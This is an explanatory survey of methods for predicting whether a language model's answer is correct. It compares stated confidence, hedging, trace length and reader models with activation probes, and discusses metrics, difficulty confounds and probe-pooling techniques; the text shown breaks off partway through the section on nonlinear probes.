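# Reading a language model's uncertainty from its text and from its activations

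## What are the two ways of reading a model's uncertainty?

A large language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so anyone who relies on its answers needs a separate estimate of how likely each one is to be correct. Researchers derive this estimate from the model's text or its activations, using a procedure called a *readout*. A *text-based readout* uses only the text the model writes, including its reasoning, its answer, and any confidence it states, such as "90%". An *activation-based readout* uses the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while writing.

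The quantity to estimate is the probability that a given answer is correct. In this literature, "uncertainty" often means something else, mainly the spread of answers a model would give if asked the same question many times. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that the word has no universally accepted formal definition for language generation. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish uncertainty $U(x)$, which depends only on the question $x$, from confidence $C(x, s)$, which also depends on a particular answer $s$ and is the quantity to estimate when predicting whether that answer is wrong.

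A model's answers can show spread even when none of them is wrong. In 2023, the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl had two defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. A model could switch between the two years and never be wrong. A model that picked up a common misconception in training can also give the same wrong answer every time, with no spread at all.

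### What a model computes as it writes

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To write the next token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one, usually with some randomness. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text. The random pick is one reason the same question can get different answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four sources of variation, along with the wording of the input, the model's parameters and the token probabilities themselves. Many models write a step-by-step *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before the answer. Any confidence the model then gives, in words or as a number, is its *stated confidence*, which most papers call "verbalized confidence".

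A language model processes each token through a series of stages called *layers*. At each layer, the model has a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called a *hidden state*. OPT-6.7b, one of two models in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, which makes about 131,000 numbers per token.

Nobody can judge an answer by looking at those numbers, and this is why researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. The simplest kind is linear:

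$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect answers, mark each as right or wrong, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the right answers and low for the wrong ones. The language model's own weights don't change. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11,835 answers to forecasting questions. Their probes combine the hidden states of many tokens, for instance by averaging them, on the grounds that no single position keeps all of the signal.

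A *text reader*, the probe's counterpart, is another model or a trained classifier that predicts from the text alone whether the answer is correct.

### Three levels of access

How a person can read a model's uncertainty depends on what they can see. With the least access, they see only text: the question, the answer, any stated confidence, and the reasoning trace if the provider shows it.

The next level adds token probabilities and repeated samples, and two methods at this level are standard baselines for probes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced *self-consistency*, in which the model writes many reasoning traces for one question and the most common final answer is chosen. The share of samples that agree with that answer closely tracks accuracy, so it can also serve as a confidence estimate. *Semantic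 Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, which groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and computes the entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ over the groups $c$. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread across different meanings. Both methods measure how much the answers vary, so neither detects a mistake that the model repeats every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit of semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

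Hidden states make up the third level. Everything below it (text, token probabilities, agreement among samples) goes under the name of *output-side signals*.

A customer who reaches a model through a company's programming interface, or API, usually has only the text. The developer has all three levels, and so does anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own hardware. A customer with only the text can still learn something about the probabilities by sending the same question ten times and comparing the answers. Farquhar and colleagues built a version of semantic entropy that needs no probabilities because GPT-4 did not expose them at first.

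Surveys often use a coarser division into "black-box" and "white-box" methods. Agnimo et al. and Ou et al. both classify token probabilities as white-box, along with hidden states. So if a study finds that white-box methods perform better, the advantage may not come from hidden states at all.

The *incremental value* of hidden states is how much they improve prediction when added to a predictor that already uses the output-side signals. *Privileged access* is a stronger notion, which requires hidden states to give information about the model's own correctness that an outside observer cannot get from the same text. Incremental value over a weak text reader does not establish privileged access, because a better reader might predict just as well from the text alone.

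### Origins, 2022 to 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested two methods of self-evaluation on models of up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, the model is given a question and an answer it produced, and is asked to label the answer true or false. The probability it assigns to "true", called P(True), is the measure of confidence, and it improved when the prompt also included several of the model's other attempts. For the second, called P(IK), short for "I know", the researchers added an output head to the model and trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. P(IK) resembles a probe but isn't strictly one, because the training also changed the model itself.

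Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. They objected to token probabilities because these measure the probability of a particular wording. If a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability even when the claim is likely to be true. They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidences had a mean squared error of 0.22, against 0.37 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, with an error of 0.10 against 0.16.

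Azaria and Mitchell fed 6,084 true and false statements on six topics to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five topics to classify statements as true or false, then tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. Prompting OPT to judge the statements gave an average accuracy of 56% at best, and the same kind of network trained on text embeddings from BERT, a much older and smaller language model, was 54% accurate.

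Most of this evidence in favor of activations comes from statements that people, not the model, had written. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, a probe on the best layer classified 64% correctly, or 71% after the researchers tuned the cut-off between "true" and "false". GPT-4, given only the text of those sentences, classified 84% correctly. The comparison is hardly fair to the probe, because GPT-4 had far more knowledge than OPT, but it shows that whether activations outperform text depends heavily on which model reads the text.

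### Scoring a readout

A good readout should have two separate properties. One is *calibration*, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The other is *discrimination*, which means that it gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

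$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on the binning. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while other papers use bins of equal width.

For discrimination the standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

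$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_{\text{right}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\text{right}} = S_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* mixes both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

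Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets five right. All ten answers fall into one bin with accuracy 0.5, so the ECE is 0.40. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41.

Now a probe scores the same answers. It gives 0.8 to five of them, of which four are right, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one is right. Each score matches the accuracy of its group, so the ECE is 0. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 16 of them, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80.

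| Readout | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% every time | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| States 50% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probe with scores 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Same probe, scores changed to 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which answers to check. The last row is no longer calibrated but still sorts the answers as well as before, because AUROC depends only on their order.

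Calibration is often easier to fix than discrimination, which AUROC measures. With some labelled answers, one can rescale the confidence scores, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a single adjustment largely fixed the miscalibration of their models trained on human feedback. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot raise the AUROC. A probe is fitted to labelled answers during training, whereas a stated confidence is usually used without such fitting. This difference probably partly explains why probes such as those of Sarfati and colleagues have a much lower ECE than stated confidence, and it makes ECE alone a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

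### Why hard questions can pass for self-knowledge

AUROC can also mislead, because a readout can get a high value by separating easy questions from hard ones without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate this with a model that answers an easy question and a harder one ten times each. It gets nine answers right on the easy question and one right on the harder one. A readout gives every answer to the easy question a score of 1 and every answer to the harder one a score of 0. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all twenty answers but 0.50 within either question, because all the scores within a question are the same.

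An *across-question test* compares answers to different questions, so recognising hard questions helps. A *within-question test* compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it does not. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how an ordinary AUROC blends the two:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

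The weight $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the two-question example, that is 18 pairs out of 100, and the readout orders 81 of the other 82 correctly, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. $\lambda$ falls to 0.005 with two hundred questions, each answered correctly half the time, and to zero with one answer per question, which is a common design. Even a high pooled figure then cannot show whether a readout detected anything about the attempt. This matters in practice because a difficulty estimate that ignored the reasoning trace reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

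Probes are vulnerable to this problem because hidden states also encode the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe on such a benchmark can score well by detecting that the question mentions 2025. The paper therefore compares the probe with a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's improvement over that classifier. To control for difficulty, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them and compares right and wrong answers only within each group.

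The within-question test is the strictest of these controls, but it drops every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The second group includes the repeated mistakes that sampling methods miss. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports probes that score well above chance within questions but below their overall AUROC. A readout with a low within-question score can still be useful, because knowing which questions are hard helps a lot when an overseer has time to check only one answer in ten.

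A within-question test also cannot detect one real form of self-knowledge, which is whether a model knows that it has learned a particular fact. Whether it has learned the fact depends on both the question and the model, and stays the same across attempts. P(IK) is computed without an answer, so it can only contain information of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues worried that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general, so they compared two models of equal size with different training data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for one model and 826 for the other. Each model's P(IK) averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. The score therefore carried some information about the specific model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

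## How is correctness predicted from a model's words?

The simplest readout adds a line to the prompt asking the model how confident it is. Other text-based readouts use the model's reasoning instead of its stated confidence. They count the hedges and checks in the reasoning trace, measure the trace's length, or give the whole argument to another model. Some also need answers already labelled right or wrong.

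| Readout | What it uses | Needs labelled answers? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase given with the answer | No | Most answers get the same few high values |
| Hedge and check counts | Phrases such as "maybe" and "let me check" | No | Vocabulary differs from model to model |
| Trace length | The number of tokens in the trace | No | Hard questions also take longer |
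| Prompted reader | The trace, usually with question and answer | No | A right answer can follow invalid steps |
| Trained classifier | Features of the text, or all of it | Yes | It can learn the topic instead of the doubt |

### Stated confidence

Researchers collect stated confidence by adding an instruction to the prompt and extracting the answer with a pattern match. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offered ten options from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range. Many other studies ask for a number from 0 to 100.

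The scale on which a model states its confidence affects the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, arithmetic word problems and common misconceptions. On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. Correct answers still tended to get higher scores than wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. But an overseer who wants to check the least certain tenth or half of Gemini's answers has few cutoffs to choose from.

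Dai and Wang then varied the scale and measured *metacognitive efficiency*, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model does the task. A value of 1 means no available information is lost. All six models, and a seventh that served as a check, scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A 0–5 scale was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 also lowered efficiency, to between 0.43 and 0.69, because the models stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. When given the unusual range of 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave numbers well outside it 21.2% of the time.

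Part of the 0–20 scale's advantage may come from how it is measured. The calculation separates confident from unconfident answers at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale, which is exactly where the common confidence values 90 and 95 fall. A new scale can therefore move many answers across the cut-off without ranking them any better. Dai and Wang leave a version without a cut-off to future work. Changing the scale is easy, so it is worth trying, but a gain of this size is too small to make a weak readout strong.

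### Why reasoning improves stated confidence

Models trained to reason at length state their confidence better than ordinary chat models. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts from the same families on six datasets. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the three exceptions were AUROCs on multiple-choice questions. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its counterpart GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

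To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut traces off after each tenth of their length and made the model answer and state its confidence at that point. In the reasoning models, calibration improved fairly steadily as the trace went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent trend, and calibration got worse in some of them.

They also had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and collected a new stated confidence from each edited version. The results on TriviaQA's trivia questions were as follows.

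| Trace the model received | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Among the edits, removing the alternatives and the backtracking did the most damage. Yoon and colleagues conclude that these behaviours let the model correct its confidence as it reasons. That is plausible, but the edit kept only the steps that supported the final answer, so it also deleted any evidence in the trace against that answer, which could by itself make the model overconfident.

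Without hedging phrases, the model became overconfident, but its AUROC improved. Yoon and colleagues attribute this improvement to the model using almost only two confidence values, 95% and 65%. But ties alone don't raise AUROC unless the ordering they replace was worse than chance. It seems more likely that the hedges had been adding noise to the ordering.

Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. For example, GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Appending "Wait" to make a reasoning model continue did not reliably help.

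Podolak and Verma (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions from five datasets and set how many tokens it had to spend reasoning before it answered and stated its confidence. Some questions required several steps of reasoning, and others only required recalling a fact. With no reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. As the token budget grew, the stated confidence approached the reliability of semantic entropy, even on the factual questions. A separate model that was given only the reasoning trace then reached an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence, a difference too small to be meaningful with 270 questions.

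Podolak and Verma infer that reasoning explores the possible answers, and that the final percentage mostly summarises how varied those answers were. On their account, the model has no latent confidence for a prompt to bring out. The reader's score fits this account, since an outsider could get about as much information from the trace as DeepSeek's own percentage contained.

The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the trace contains the signal. An AUROC of 0.56 shows that the model did not *state* a useful confidence without reasoning. Its hidden states could still have held information that never reached the stated number, and Podolak and Verma trained no probe to look for it. This is plausible because Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) score predicted correctness from the question alone, although only after training. A probe on the hidden states at a reasoning budget of zero would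 help test this. If it also scored about 0.56, the case against latent confidence would be much stronger.

### Hedges and checks

Hedging in ordinary answers predicts errors poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, and marked hedges such as "I think" or "might" in the replies. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to give an AUROC above 0.56. When models guessed wrong instead of asking for the missing detail, they hedged about as often as when they answered complete questions wrong (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference within chance). All five models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these figures apply only to final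 answers, not reasoning traces.

Traces contain many more hedges, and also the checks that may settle them. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, combine the two in a *hedge-to-verify ratio*:

$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v + 1}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hedging phrases in the trace and $v$ is the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6/3 = 2. With five checks it would score 1, which indicates less unresolved doubt. Each model gets its own phrase lists, built from 90 unlabelled traces. The method starts from seed words that several language models agree on and collects phrases of one to three words that occur in at least nine of the traces. It then uses text embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, to classify each phrase as a hedge, a check or neither.

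Across seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the ratio predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.745 for stated confidence and 0.741 for semantic entropy, which needed ten samples per question. Putting the ratio and stated confidence on a common scale and adding them gave 0.790. A quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and their answers were right 96.1% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for all answers.

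The share of traces without hedges depended heavily on the model. It was 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.9% (7 of 775) for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only four of those seven were right. Customers of both models see a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace itself, so a hedge count partly measures the style of the summary.

A trace may also lack hedges simply because the question was easy. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 models. Among the text-only models, answers were right 13.9 percentage points less often when the trace expressed doubt. To compare traces within each question, they then took eight traces per question from Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems. In the reasoning version, accuracy was almost the same with or without expressed doubt (a difference of 0.6 points), while traces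 with a self-correction were right 26.7 points more often. So for this one small model, doubt mostly marked hard questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) holds the item, the model and the length constant, and still finds more hedges in wrong traces on one of its two tasks, with no clear difference on the other.

Another label in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, whether the certainty in a trace matched the strength of its reasoning, predicted correctness even better. It made a difference of 30.5 points within questions. However, GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, which makes it easy to call a wrong trace overconfident. A reader without the answer may not do as well.

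### The length of the trace

The length of a reasoning trace can be measured without a phrase list or a change to the prompt. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) treats shorter traces as more confident and tests this on ten datasets with six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 or 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence. Length and stated confidence detect partly different mistakes. For the four models with 32 billion parameters, rescaling the two scores to the same spread and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 cases.

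Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to *forking tokens*, which are points where several continuations have substantial probability. Many are words such as "maybe" or "wait", and longer traces contain more of them. Counting a single word can predict correctness as well as trace length does. For OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, the count of "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.814 and trace length gave 0.810, although the researchers had access to the correctness labels when they chose the word.

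Wrong answers may be longer simply because hard questions take more steps. Training may also contribute, since GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so longer wrong answers receive a smaller penalty. Devic and colleagues tested both explanations. Length still predicted correctness among questions that GPT-4o had rated as similarly difficult, and also after training with a variant of GRPO that drops the division. Neither test is decisive, because difficulty can vary a lot within one of GPT-4o's levels, and the training raised the average AUROC only from 0.558 to 0.591.

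They also concluded that length becomes informative only through reasoning training. Althoubi (2026) disputes this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with the same weights and their reasoning mode on and off, and found no difference in how well length predicted correctness on open-ended mathematics. Length reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, and the strongest result in the study came from a model with no reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions Althoubi reproduced the earlier numbers, so the answer format seems to explain the disagreement. Presumably even an ordinary model writes out its working for an open-ended problem, so the length of its trace can vary.

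A length cut-off that works for one model may be useless for another. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides the answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in the third and fourth tenths and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% right even in its longest tenth, only a few points below its best. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but even within one model many right traces were long and many wrong ones short. Length is therefore better for ranking a large batch of answers than for judging a single one.

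### Another model as the reader

A prompted reader usually gets the question, the trace and the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Unlike a word count, it can follow an argument. Its estimate draws on both clues in the trace and its own knowledge of the subject, and an experiment has to separate the effects of the two. An overseer whose reader is weaker than the model has to rely mainly on the clues.

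Even a reader that checked every reasoning step perfectly would misjudge some answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models, trained on grade-school mathematics problems, whose reasoning traces a program can verify. On problems like those in training, valid traces and right answers almost always occurred together. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace, so a reader that took invalid reasoning to mean a wrong answer would have rejected them.

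Conversely, a model's reasoning can stay almost the same when its answer changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, showed eight models documents that contradicted what they had learned, such as one claiming that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician. The prompt either presented the document as a source the user had found or told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. In those cases, the two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as pairs that ended in the same answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about Seki's comet and his guitar teaching under both prompts.

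Jeripity Venkata concludes that a monitor should look at a model's expressions of confidence rather than its argument. The evidence for both parts of this conclusion is weak. The similarity score comes from sentence embeddings, which respond mainly to subject matter, so two texts about the same astronomer will score as similar even if a single decisive sentence differs. And on obscure facts, the models' confidence ratings from 1 to 5 correlated at only 0.134 with whether the model had known the fact, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

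### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, even a very simple one, can learn which features of the text go with mistakes. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a logistic regression predicts correctness from the text in which the model assesses its own confidence. Its inputs are a few measures of length and counts of hedges, connectives such as "because", self-corrections such as "wait", and words such as "stuck" and "guess". On three of six benchmarks, it matched or beat the model's own yes-or-no confidence judgements. On two others, a similar classifier applied to the attempted answer did best. The models' text therefore contained information about their correctness that their stated judgements left out.

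Features can also describe the structure of the reasoning. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) gives every sentence in a trace one of eight labels, including Plan, Explore, Verify and Monitor. Its classifier uses the share of tokens under each label and the frequency of each of the 64 possible transitions, such as from Explore to Verify. It can therefore distinguish a trace with exploration followed by verification from one with only exploration, even if both contain the same number of hedges.

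Surface features predict correctness much better in some subjects than in others. *CoRA* (2026) trains models to make their confidence match their reasoning. On medical and elementary science questions, many of its AUROCs from linguistic features alone were between 0.50 and 0.60. The values were higher in mathematics, where the AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.592 after ordinary GRPO training and 0.741 after the paper's method, so training can make correctness easier to predict from a model's text.

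A classifier can also learn which questions are hard rather than which answers are correct. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists phrases associated with lower confidence in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The list includes "really stuck", as expected, but also "km upstream", which identifies a type of word problem about boats. A within-question test would reveal whether a classifier relies on phrases like "km upstream".

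The most flexible option is to fine-tune a language model on whole labeled traces, so that it learns its own features. This takes more data and computing power than a regression on word counts. Probes have little or no advantage over this kind of text reader.

### What a text reader can know

Whether an answer is correct depends only on the question and the answer, and a text reader normally sees both. A reader that doesn't know enough to judge the answer from these alone can use the reasoning trace as further evidence.

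Some of the evidence about whether an answer is correct is in the alternatives the model considered. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers a question about ancient Athens with "Cleisthenes", brings up Pericles, and rejects him because he came later. Its stated confidence falls when it brings up Pericles and recovers after it rejects him. A reader can see the rival answer and the model's reason for rejecting it, and can check that reason by looking up the dates.

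Checks are informative if the reader can repeat them. When a model substitutes its solution back into an equation, the reader can redo the arithmetic and see whether the check was real. When a model recalls a fact, the reader often has nothing to redo. The last check in the Athens example is the model's remark that it doesn't think it is mixing up any details, and the remark would look the same if the model were mixing them up. This is probably one reason text predicts correctness better in mathematics than in medicine.

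A reader can also look for uncorrected contradictions, such as two values for the same quantity or a final answer that doesn't follow from the last step. A mistake that the model makes consistently produces no such contradictions. Comparing several traces doesn't always help either, because reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 0.379 with reasoning off to 0.509 with it on, and it rose in all nine other comparisons too.

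## How is correctness predicted from a model's activations?

A probe's usefulness depends on which part of the model the activations come from, at what point in the answer they are recorded, and how carefully its builders rule out simpler explanations for its success.

### Building a probe

Training a correctness probe requires answers labelled as correct or incorrect, usually to a few hundred or several thousand questions with known solutions. Researchers can label code by running automatic tests, and mathematics by comparing the answer with the known result. For open-ended answers, they usually need another language model to check, for example, whether "the FBI" matches "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

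Next, researchers record the model's hidden states at one or more layers and tokens. They can do this while the model writes or afterwards, because running the finished text through the model again gives the same states. They then fit the linear probe $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, also called logistic regression, by choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average *log loss*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bigl[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

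Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A predicted probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so probes are often well calibrated on questions like those they were trained on.

A hidden state usually has more numbers than there are labelled answers. With 2,560 weights and 355 answers, some choice of weights will almost always separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalize large weights or first compress the hidden states to fewer dimensions.

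A probe has to be tested on questions that were not in its training data, and all the answers to one question have to stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the question. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) applies the same rule to multiple-choice questions by keeping all the options of a question together.

### Choosing a layer and a token

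A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt is therefore the first that can reflect the whole question, and the one at the last token of the answer is the first that can reflect the whole answer. Most probes read the hidden state at one of these two tokens.

Correctness is usually easiest to predict from layers somewhat past the middle of the model. Sarfati and colleagues got their best results from layers 19 to 24 of a 36-layer forecasting model. Activations near the final layer probably have more to do with the next token than with the answer as a whole.

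Sarfati and colleagues tried 756 probes, one for each combination of 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and seven positions. Some of these will do well on a given test set by luck, so reporting the best one inflates the result. They seem to have chosen the probe for this model by its score on the test questions, so that score is probably a little too high. For two other models, they chose the probe using separate validation questions.

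*Nested cross-validation* avoids the problem. Researchers set aside some of the answers as a test portion, compare layers and penalties using only the remaining answers, refit the best combination on those, and score it once on the test portion. They then repeat the procedure with other splits.

### Pooling over a long trace

A reasoning trace may have thousands of tokens, each with its own hidden state. A probe can use only the last state, or it can *pool* the states $h_1, \dots, h_N$ by combining them into a summary of fixed size. A pooled probe has to be trained separately from a last-token probe, because hidden states have different averages and spreads at different positions. A direction that works at the last token may not work elsewhere, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out.

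*Mean pooling* averages the token states, $\bar{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i$. With a linear probe, scoring the average state gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores, as long as $\sigma$ is applied after averaging. Researchers can therefore see which tokens raised or lowered the score. But one decisive sentence barely changes the average of a long trace.

*Attention pooling* gives each token a weight and learns the weights during training:

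$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

The vector $q$ determines which tokens count most. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model, attention probes ranked answers well but were overconfident. Two studies of probes for monitoring safety found problems with long texts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did worse than mean pooling, especially on long responses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces the weighted average with the single highest-scoring token, so that a short passage isn't averaged away in a long context. Neither study predicted correctness, so probes that do may not have the same problems.

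*Covariance pooling* records which features occur together at the same token. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. One trace has the states (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so mean pooling cannot distinguish them, but the average product of the two numbers is 0.5 in the first trace and 0 in the second. The method comes from genetics. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* explains that a protein may bind to RNA only if a certain sequence sits exactly on a loop.

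For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the table of all such products would have almost 17 million entries. Two learned matrices $L$ and $R$ therefore reduce each state to $k$ numbers before the multiplication:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (L^\top h_i)(R^\top h_i)^\top$$

Sarfati and colleagues set $k$ to 64 and chose this method for their forecasting model because it ranked answers as well as attention pooling did and was better calibrated. The gain over mean pooling can be small. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for a mean-pooled probe.

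### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only add up evidence. A nonlinear one can also respond to combinations, for example by passing the hidden state through a small neural network:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\bigr)$$

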